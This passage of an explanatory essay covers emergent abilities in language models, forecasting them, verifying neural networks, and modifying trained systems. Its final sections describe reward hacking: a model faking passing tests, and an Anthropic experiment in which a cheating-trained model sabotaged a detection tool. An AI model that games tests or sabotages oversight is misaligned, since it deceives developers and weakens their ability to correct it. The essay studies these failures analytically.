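The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as the model improves, but the score for whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. A test with few questions makes the climb look even sharper. With 100 questions, a model that gets 0.1% of answers right has a 90% chance of getting none, so it seems to lack the ability entirely. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real mistakes, but it still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

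Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 30% while a wrong option stays at 40%, its score on that question does not change. It gets full credit as soon as the right option becomes more probable than the wrong one.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps in ability in a large collection of tests were measured by exact match or multiple choice. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, the answers improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance on the original score. The team also created jumps where nobody had reported any, for instance by requiring digit classifiers to get up to ten MNIST images right in a row.

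Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scores could hide gradual progress. They did not think this explained every jump, because some occurred on classification tasks, which do not require long answers. Multiple-choice scoring may explain some of those, but performance on a few tasks, including French-to-English translation, jumped even under scores that give partial credit.

Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can measure the wrong thing. The correct answer to 4,237 + 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 may have only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000. Someone who needs the sum needs the whole answer to be right, so for them the jump is real even if the model improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is stronger as a point about prediction, since a researcher who measures single tokens can see progress before any complete answer is right.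 They explicitly do not claim that large models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Loss thresholds and differences between runs

Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same text and tested them on twelve tasks throughout training. At equal loss, models of different sizes got about the same scores. On eight tasks, scores rose as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four, two collections of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which is the loss of a model that gives each correct token a probability of 11%.

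The threshold remained when the team scored the exam questions by the probability of the correct option, which can change gradually. The squared error of the probabilities had already been improving before the threshold, but it can improve without the model getting better at choosing answers. The value of 2.2 applies only to this combination of text, tokens and architecture.

A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, described by Berti and colleagues, suggests one reason for such thresholds. Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, the model learned almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to learn them. A model has limited capacity, and when biographies are rare enough, using that capacity for other text lowers the loss more. The jump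 also appeared in the loss, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause it.

Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed. As a result, some seeds gave a smooth curve of accuracy against size and others a sudden jump.

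The chance of success changed gradually with model size. If it rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four model sizes, the most common outcome still switches from failure to success halfway. Researchers who train one model per size see only the switch. There was also a real minimum size, since no single-layer network could handle the longer numbers.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues randomised the last layer of a small language model and retrained it 80 times for each mixture of news text and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero because their answers were not in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, which were also visible in the loss. With more than 20%, all runs scored around chance or better. Much of this jump in scores came from learning the answer format, so it is weak evidence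 of when a model acquires the knowledge that an exam is meant to test.

Berti and colleagues also report an analysis of two collections of open models (1,186 and 4,569 models) that found no sharp jump on any of twelve tests. Pooling models from many developers could hide jumps that occur at different sizes in different families. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody knows in general which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

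### Predicting an ability from smaller models

Developers can predict a large model's pretraining loss from small models quite well. In the usual formula, the loss falls towards a fixed minimum as a power of the number of weights and of the amount of data. The model's performance on a particular task is harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one team's experiments but rose and fell in another's, partly because the teams used different numbers of answer choices.

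Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training text stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models with equal loss on the same text have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted which ones. They also found that even the trend in loss is easy to miss with small models. They couldn't see it when they tried four combinations of training settings at each size, and their estimate of it became accurate only with 256.

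Loss on general text is a poor guide to ability when comparing models from different families. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models on difficult reasoning tests. The ranking by loss on web text had a correlation of 0.36 with the ranking by test results, where 1 would mean the same order. They then gave each model worked solutions and measured how well it predicted the next token, with more weight on informative tokens such as rare words. Ranking the models by a combination of these measures raised the correlation to 0.81. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial step when given the steps before it, which a score for final answers does not detect.

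van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get information from small models by giving them help. In the simplest version, the prompt contains the first part of a worked solution, without the final answer. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hint gets longer, and a longer hint has much the same effect as a larger model. Suppose a model gets half the problems right when it sees 60% of each solution, and one trained with ten times as much computation needs only 40%. If this continues, each further factor of ten replaces another 20% of the solution, so a model with 1,000 times the original computation should get half of them right without any hint.

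For their most detailed forecast, the researchers used a different kind of hint, where a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each token. They fitted a curve to results from small models and predicted how a model trained with at least 1,000 times as much computation would score on school mathematics problems. The larger model scored 25.9%, and the prediction was within 3 percentage points. An ordinary extrapolation from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, the median error was 4.3 points with the simpler hints and 21 with the ordinary method.

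This weakens the claim that nobody can predict an ability while small models score near zero. But the method can only help estimate when models will pass an existing test, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought of testing. It also needs worked solutions to the test or a stronger model to give hints.

### What would deserve the word

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that accuracy curves are the wrong place to look for emergence. In physics, a property is emergent if it allows a much shorter description of a system that still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and speed and ignore the individual molecules. Emergence in this sense requires no sudden change. A program may start working only when someone adds its last loop, but that jump in performance does not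 make its new ability emergent.

The equivalent for a language model would be a few internal quantities that explain how it does something, so that researchers could ignore the individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues look for signs such as a simpler internal organisation that appears with scale, compressed representations that the model actually uses, or a mechanism that carries over to different tasks. The small network that adds numbers on circles partly meets this standard, because five frequencies describe most of what its weights do. However, it was trained only to add, so addition is not an unplanned ability.

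They also distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" systems. Water is a knowledge-out system, because its molecules all follow the same simple rules and any complex pattern must come from their interactions. A language model is a knowledge-in system, since training adjusts every weight using an enormous amount of human writing. Much of the structure may already be in that writing, so an impressive ability is weak evidence that the model has reorganised itself.

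One of the more promising cases that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, although its training data contained only lists of moves. Krakauer and colleagues still consider the evidence incomplete, partly because another study described the mechanism as a large collection of separate rules of thumb. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and note that most of the 137 abilities listed by Wei and colleagues have never been tested against it.

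This definition helps decide whether anyone has understood an ability, but not whether developers should have expected it. A model could acquire a dangerous skill through thousands of overlapping rules, and its developers would be just as surprised.

### A learner that nobody wrote

If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a language model will usually continue with the French for it. A model can also learn a new way of labelling sentences from a few examples, even if the user has just made it up. The weights do not change during any of this. Nobody wrote the procedure that large language models use to learn from a prompt. Gradient descent, which people did write, produced it during training.

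Shivam Garg, Dimitris Tsipras, Percy Liang and Gregory Valiant studied a simple version of in-context learning in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). They trained a transformer on sequences of numbers instead of text. For each sequence, they drew 20 hidden random weights. The transformer saw a series of inputs, each made of 20 numbers and followed by their weighted sum, and had to predict each sum from its input and the earlier examples.

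With two hidden weights instead of 20, the examples might be (1, 1) → 2 and (2, 1) → 5. Subtracting the first example from the second shows that the first weight is 3, so the second weight is −1 and the answer for (4, 2) is 10. The standard method for such problems is least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. If there are too few examples to determine the weights, the usual choice is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

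The transformer's predictions were very close to those of least squares, whether it had seen few examples or many. After 40 examples, its average squared error was below 0.001, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Memory can't explain this accuracy, because even the closest match to a new set of hidden weights among the roughly 32 million sets used in training would typically give an error of about 0.2.

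When Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on problems in which most hidden weights were zero, its predictions instead matched those of lasso, a method statisticians designed for that situation. So the kind of problem in the training data determined which estimator the transformer imitated. But similar predictions don't prove that the transformer carries out the same steps as the estimator. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified transformer layer can perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, and that training can produce weights that do this.

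It is less clear what language models do with the examples in a prompt. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy on many classification tasks hardly fell. The examples may have helped mainly by showing the model which familiar task to do and what an answer should look like. A Google team later swapped the labels systematically, so that positive reviews were labeled negative. Large models often followed the swapped labels, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meaning. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found that putting examples in a prompt changed a language model's predictions differently than training it on the same examples with gradient descent.

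Learning within a prompt may also explain other abilities that seemed separate. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), some of them can be broken down into memory, knowledge of language and working out the task from examples. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which models from four families, given no examples in the prompt, did little better than guessing on all but two of 22 tasks. Those two tested memory and grammar. Berti and colleagues doubt that this still holds, because much newer models do well on difficult tests. For the models of that time, though, the study suggests that many of the jumps came from a growing ability to learn from examples.

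### Whether the loss specified these abilities

Someone who regards training as algorithm design can reply that the loss specified all this indirectly. Web pages contain vocabulary lists, solved exercises and tables whose rows follow a pattern. A model that can work out the pattern predicts the next token better, so training on such pages favours models that learn within a prompt. Krakauer and colleagues likewise suggest that training on language may have implicitly "programmed" the models. The regression experiment fits this account well. Garg and colleagues chose new hidden weights for every sequence, so a transformer could do well only by learning from that sequence's examples, and a statistician could have named the best method in advance.

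Developers now also train for many of these abilities deliberately. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks rewards correct mathematics and working programs. Other abilities, such as writing a network's weights number by number, seem to be unplanned.

Developers can't use the reply that "predicting text requires it" to predict which abilities a model will acquire, because it is also true of abilities that models fail to acquire. For example, web pages contain products of large numbers, and predicting those reliably requires multiplication. But the transformers that Bai and colleagues trained on four-digit multiplication failed to learn it from answers alone.

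The training objective can still be a good explanation of an ability after it has been discovered. Once researchers know that a model learns from its prompt, they can look for the patterns in the training text that made this useful, remove them and see whether the ability disappears. A prediction has to name the ability before anyone has seen it. GPT-3's developers knew exactly what its loss measured, but they could not infer from this that a larger left-to-right model would pass the Word in Context test. The loss measures how well a model predicts each token. It doesn't list the tasks that the finished model should be able to do, and people would need such a list to call a missing ability a fault.

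Even when people have named an ability and are working towards it, they may badly misjudge when it will arrive. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

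Todd thinks he expected too little partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and partly because he misread a steady trend, so his error is not evidence of a jump. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and an equal step from 10% goes to 20%, not 12%. However, his prediction for the length of software tasks that AI could complete by the end of 2026 seemed on track.

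The largest forecasting errors concerned mathematical discovery. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published its models' solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. The researchers could easily name this ability, and developers were already training models to do mathematics, but the median estimate was still almost three decades too late.

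## Testing and proving what a learned system does

Computer scientists define a program's correctness relative to a specification, a standard that settles which answers are acceptable. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018) defines a specification as a set of acceptable pairs of inputs and outputs, and a program is correct if every pair it produces is in the set. The set can allow several outputs for one input. For example, a route planner may return any of three equally short routes. The three-step rule for the Luhn check determines the whole set, but nobody can write down the set for reading digits, and developers have only a sample of it.

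### When a wrong answer is a malfunction

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Turner (2020) points out in *Computational Intention* that this definition is only mathematics until someone decides that a program must obey it. If the program then returns 3 for 12 and 18, its programmer has to fix it, because the answer should be 6. Suppose instead that someone finds the same program on a scrap of paper, runs it a few times and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. The definition is now a theory about what the program does, and if the program returns 3 for 12 and 18, the finder rejects the theory instead of changing the program.

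The formula Nanda and colleagues found for their modular addition network is a theory in this sense. The labels on the MNIST images act as a specification, but only for those images. For any other image, developers intend the network to read it as people would.

Philosophers disagree about whether software can malfunction. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An object dysfunctions when it does its job worse than others of its type, like a car's starter motor with missing teeth. It misfunctions when it does its job but causes avoidable harm, like a camera that takes good pictures but burns the photographer's hand. They argue that software cannot dysfunction, because all copies of a program are the same. If every copy gives a wrong answer, the fault is in the design, and the program may be correctly following a design that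 nobody wanted. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this assumes engineers have complete control over what a machine does. They argue that so many people and systems now help create and run software that it can perform badly without a hardware failure or a design error.

Testing a learner is different from testing the model it produces, because the learner can carry out every step of gradient descent correctly and still produce a model that is useless for its purpose. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) gives an example from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers trained models on chest scans of Covid patients and used a collection of children's scans as the healthy comparison group, so the models learned to tell adults from children. The learner worked correctly and the models fitted their examples, but the developers had chosen unsuitable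 data.

*Miscomputation in software* (2017) raises the same problem in a dialogue about a bad result from Google Translate. One suggestion is that nothing went wrong, because the system followed the specification of its learning algorithms. Another is that the real specification must have been to translate well and accurately, but this sounds more like a marketing slogan. Both suggestions are partly right. Users do want good, accurate translations, and they can often use that standard to recognise a bad one, but it does not settle which of two reasonable translations is correct.

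Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, argue that a trained model has no functional specification of its own, so people should assess it together with its data and its learner. They distinguish three kinds of error. The children's scans would be an error of design, and a wrong label is an error of prediction. In an error of justification, the model gives the right label for a bad reason, as a classifier did when it told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. A test in which most wolves stand in snow would not reveal this error.

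Manganini (2025) argues in *Bias and Miscomputation* that existing theories of correctness can't determine which function a system implements. She proposes that correctness depends on agreement among the people who use the system, not only on its designer's intentions. This may explain who has the authority to call an answer wrong, but a developer can't use it to predict what a model will do with the next input.

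### How many trials a claim needs

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) contrasts tax software with a system that captions pictures. Someone can in principle specify the right result for each part of a tax calculation, even if nobody has written it down yet. Captions have no such specification, so developers expect some bad ones and ask how often they occur.

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, and someone tries *n* inputs chosen independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

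(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A hundred trials without a failure show that the rate is below about 3%, and 10,000 show that it is below 0.03%. To support a claim of one failure in a million, a developer needs three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the developer needs 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

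Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to self-driving cars in 2016. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least this safe, developers would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and if the software changed during that time, the earlier miles might no longer count.

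The rule also requires the trials to be independent and to come from the conditions in which people will use the system. A thousand video frames of one street are not a thousand independent trials. If a hospital buys a new scanner, a test on images from the old one no longer supports the same claim. The rule doesn't protect against someone who chooses inputs deliberately, either. Suppose a model misbehaves only when given one particular string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a test of three million random ones has only a 1 in 70,000 chance of including it.

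### Arguing about untested inputs

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. This applies to both written and trained programs, as does the 3/*n* rule. But someone who has the code of a written program can often combine a few tests with reasoning about the code.

A Luhn program goes through a card number digit by digit and keeps a running total. Each digit adds either its own value or its doubled value, which gives 20 cases to check. The total starts at zero, which is correct. If the total is correct before a step and the step adds the right amount, it is still correct afterward, so it is correct at the end of any card number. An engineer can therefore show that the total is correct for 10¹⁶ card numbers by checking 20 cases and reading a few lines of code.

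A proof of correctness applies only to the program as written, and the compiler or processor could still have a fault. As Turner notes, running a program tests the program, compiler and processor together. Engineers therefore use both proof and testing for critical systems.

The digit reader has no loop that treats all images alike. For a given image, each of its 64 hidden units is either on or off, where off means its output is zero. Under each pattern of on and off units, the network computes one set of weighted sums. There can be up to 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 18 billion billion, and a correct answer under one gives an engineer little reason to expect a correct answer under another. Engineers can make the argument for written networks with exact certificates, and may be able to make part of it for trained networks whose method researchers have found. For most trained networks, they need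 a computer to work through the patterns.

### Proving bounds on a network's outputs

Even without a complete specification, people can often state a property that must always hold. Verification tools for neural networks usually take a property of the form "if the inputs are within these bounds, the outputs are within those bounds". They then look for a counterexample or prove that none exists.

The oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers replaced a lookup table of about two gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and chooses one of five answers: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), one property is that the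 network must never answer "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Another common property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input make only a small difference to the output. For a network *f* and a known input *x*₀, it requires that

if ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars measure distance, and ε and δ are small numbers that the user chooses. Accurate networks often lack this property, called robustness. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to see made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Robustness is only part of correctness, since a network that answers "3" for every image is perfectly robust.

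A network with two inputs shows how a proof works. One hidden unit computes max(0, *a* − *b*), the other computes max(0, *b* − *a*), and the output is their sum. The simplest method, interval bounds, starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates the range of every later number:

| | Narrow input range | Wide input range |
|---|---|---|
| Input *a* | 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Input *b* | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
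| First unit | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Calculated range of output | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| True range of output | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

For the narrow range, the method proves that the output is at least 0.8. For the wide range, it cannot prove that the output stays below 1.5, although this is true, because it adds the two units' highest values even though both units can never be on together. A verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If *a* is at least *b*, the second unit is off and the output is *a* − *b*, which is at most 1. If *b* is larger, the first unit is off and the output is *b* − *a*, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input in the range, which proves that the output stays below 1.5.

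Each unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a method that could find one quickly, whichever network it was given, would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The condition "*p* or *q* or *r*" then becomes

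1 − max(0, 1 − *p* − *q* − *r*)

which is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. "Not *p*" is 1 − *p*. A network can add up many such conditions, and further units deal with inputs between 0 and 1. If there are 50 conditions, the output reaches 50 only if some choice of true and false satisfies them all. A verifier that could always tell whether the output stays below 50 could therefore solve any puzzle of this kind.

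Practical cases are often easier than the worst case. Modern tools such as α,β-CROWN calculate quick bounds first and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose. Katz and colleagues' tool handled ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden units each, though some proofs took hours. A digit reader that researchers often use to compare verifiers has about 4,800 hidden units and 166,000 weights. The annual verification competition has included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only for very small changes to the image. GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many weights as VGG-16, and nobody can express "never gives dangerous medical advice" as bounds on its inputs and outputs.

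### Proofs that fail on real computers

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same calculation gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit-reading networks whose behaviour depends on such differences. One got 98.11% of the test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the same software and graphics processor handled ten images at a time instead of one. The team tested eight verifiers, and none detected the precision-sensitive network.

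These networks were sabotaged, and rounding usually changes an ordinary network's outputs only slightly. But the result matters to anyone who receives a network and a proof from someone they don't trust. Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could give a real guarantee if the computer running the network always used the same precision and order of operations, and the verifier followed them exactly, but many graphics processors vary the order from run to run. The exact certificates for written networks don't have this problem.

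### One specification for training and proof

Developers who want a robust network usually state robustness twice, once as a penalty in the training code and once as a query for the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the two can disagree even for simple properties. They also criticise VNN-LIB, the standard query language. The robustness formula fits on one line, but for a small image classifier it takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. The language also cannot express comparisons between two networks, and it has no formal definition, so users cannot be sure that a query means what they intended.

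VNN-LIB also has no way to refer to a data set, and nobody can define which grids of pixels are pictures of digits. Users therefore have to approximate the set of such pictures with small regions around known images. A proof for those regions does not cover a new person's handwriting that falls outside them.

Cordeiro and colleagues propose that developers write the property once, in a proper specification language, and that a compiler translate it for both training and verification. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, a co-author of that paper, describes how a language called Vehicle does this. Her example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed, with a network controlling the brakes. If the gap is closing at speed *v* and the brakes slow the car at rate *B*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*B* to avoid a collision. At 20 metres per second and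 a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. The proof that the car is safe has three parts:

1. Whenever the gap is larger than *v*²/2*B*, the network brakes at a rate of at least *B*. A network verifier proves this.
2. The result still holds after converting between real distances and speeds and the scaled numbers, from −1 to 1, that the network uses.
3. A car that brakes this hard with this much room never hits the car in front. This follows from the laws of motion, and a general theorem prover can check it.

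For training, the compiler turns the property in part 1 into a numerical penalty that gradient descent can reduce. A simple choice is max(0, *B* − braking rate), which is zero when the network brakes hard enough and grows as it brakes less. A low penalty in training does not prove the property, so the verifier must still check the finished network. Translating "and", "or" and especially "for all inputs" into such penalties is an open problem. According to Komendantskaya, the only well-known fuzzy logic that handles statements about all inputs soundly and completely is unsuitable for gradient descent.

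Verifiers are themselves large programs with bugs, so it helps if they output evidence that a much smaller program can check. Suppose a verifier reports that no counterexample exists because one would need *x* ≤ 1, *y* ≤ 1 and *x* + *y* ≥ 3. The evidence is an instruction to add the first two conditions, which gives *x* + *y* ≤ 2 and contradicts the third. Researchers have written a checker for such evidence from the verifier Marabou and proved the checker correct. It calculates with exact numbers, so rounding errors cannot affect the result, but that result applies to the ideal network and not necessarily to the one running in the car.

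Both papers conclude that the usual contrast between programming by algorithm and programming by data is less fundamental than it seems. Robustness concerns inputs that are not in the data, so developers have to specify it however they build the system. This conclusion holds for properties that people can state, but for fuzzy tasks those properties cover only part of what people want, and examples have to supply the rest.

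### Opacity in networks and in code

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell separates three reasons why people can't understand an algorithm. Its owner may keep it secret, or the people it affects may not be able to read code. The third reason, which applies even to experts with full access, is that a learned model may combine its inputs in ways that do not match human reasoning. Her examples include a network that reads handwritten digits without dividing the task into steps people would recognise, such as finding a bar or a loop. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) makes a similar point about repairs. A debugger can stop a conventional program at the line where it fails, but the cause of a network's mistake is spread across its weights.

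Defenders of learned systems can reply that large conventional programs are opaque too. De Haas and Houkes write that software has become too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault. The Heartbleed bug, a missing check on the length of a message, exposed passwords and encryption keys on a large share of the world's secure websites. It was in public code for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Proofs do not always help people understand a program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard De Millo and colleagues objected in 1979 that proofs of program correctness are typically too long and cumbersome for a reader to see why the conclusion follows.

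The reply is right that written code can be opaque, as Creel's climate models are, and that learned models can be clear, as the small decision tree is. But size can't fully explain why some systems are opaque. The digit reader's weights take up about 106 kilobytes, roughly the size of 2,600 lines of code. A competent programmer could read a program that long in a few days and explain what most of its parts do. Nobody can do this for a typical trained network of the same size by reading its weights.

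Programmers usually divide code into parts with separate jobs, so they can work on one part without thinking about the others. When someone found the Heartbleed bug, other engineers could see what was wrong and add the missing check. Training does not require such divisions, although some networks develop them. Written code can also lose them after years of local fixes. The critics are therefore right that how a program is made affects how easily people can understand it, but the effect comes from the structure that each method tends to produce.

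Creel also counts knowing what happened when a program ran on a particular machine with particular data as a kind of transparency, one that neither readable code nor a known algorithm provides. Conventional software can lack it as easily as a network can. Developers can improve it in both cases by recording the inputs, software versions and hardware. Such records would have helped to explain why one of Szász and colleagues' digit readers gave different answers depending on how many images it processed at once.

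## Changing what a learned system does

*Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's AI search feature had trouble with the question "was 1995 30 years ago", and still had trouble with similar questions, such as "was 1996 30 years ago", after Google had worked on the problem. A conventional program would answer both questions with one line that subtracts the years, so correcting that line would correct the answer for every year. Networks written from rules also allow this kind of repair, as the weekday network with one wrong constant did.

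A trained model usually has no single line of code that developers can edit to correct a fault. They can change the data, the reward, the weights or the software around the model, and then they have to test what else has changed. Repairing ordinary code can also cause new faults, but a programmer can look up which other parts of the program use the edited line.

### Removing material from the data

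The simplest way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training data. Developers score each document with a list of keywords or a small classifier, drop those that score too high, and train on the rest. The Chinese company Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October 2026 with weights anyone can download. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the text and the reinforcement learning tasks while trying to preserve the model's general coding skills.

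Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and tested both on finding and exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, filtered | 81.0% |
| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Someone who can debug a program can often find its weak points, so training on ordinary code probably supplied much of the remaining improvement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the new filter could not undo what K3 had already learned.

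Filtering seems to work better on facts than on skills. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons before pretraining a model with about 7 billion weights. Even 10,000 steps of further training on such text did not give the model knowledge of the subject, though it could still use the information when a prompt contained it.

As a side effect, defenders lose the same abilities as attackers. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations check their own old software, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably worse at that too. Anthropic has studied a way to avoid this by confining knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses to separate modules that developers can switch on or off. If a model's weights are public, though, anyone who downloads it could also switch the modules on or off.

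### Changing what training rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, but developers often can't directly measure what they want. For instance, they want a program that works, but they reward one that passes a set of tests. Some programs pass without working, such as one that stops early and reports success before the tests have run.

Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, that this trick always passes, and that a model tries it in 1% of its attempts. As a simplification, let each round of training multiply the probability of each approach by its average reward and then rescale. The odds of cheating then grow by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, per round:

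| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass the tests | Programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| 6 | 93% | 95% | 2% |

A developer who sees only the test results would think training was going well. Real learners change more gradually, but they move in the same direction as long as the model sometimes tries cheating and gets more reward for it than for doing the task honestly.

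In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately let a model learn to cheat. They trained it on documents that described ways of cheating, then on real coding tasks that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat on those tasks and also began to misbehave on others. When the team asked it to work on the code of a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

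Closing the loophole works only for tricks that someone has noticed. The team also tried changing the instructions during training, telling the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model kept cheating, but its misbehaviour elsewhere was 75–90% lower. Rewarding the same actions had a different effect because they no longer broke a rule.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, described in his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) how such problems could end in catastrophe. Machine learning makes people better at reaching goals they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but not necessarily the goals they care about, such as less crime. He feared that as AI systems make more of the decisions, the measurable goals will gradually displace the others, and that training may also produce systems that seek influence because it helps them score well.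 MacDiarmid's experiment gives both worries some support, since the model went from gaming tests to sabotaging oversight. But the team set out to produce the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often it would arise in ordinary training.

Developers are relying more on reinforcement learning, which gives the problem more chances to occur. IT之家's news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, in Chinese, describes an exchange about this in December 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed an industry-wide limit on how low pretraining loss may go. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that reinforcement learning makes models more capable without changing that loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. A limit on pretraining could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning,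 where badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. As with a test suite, developers could meet the limit without achieving its purpose.

### Narrow training with wide effects

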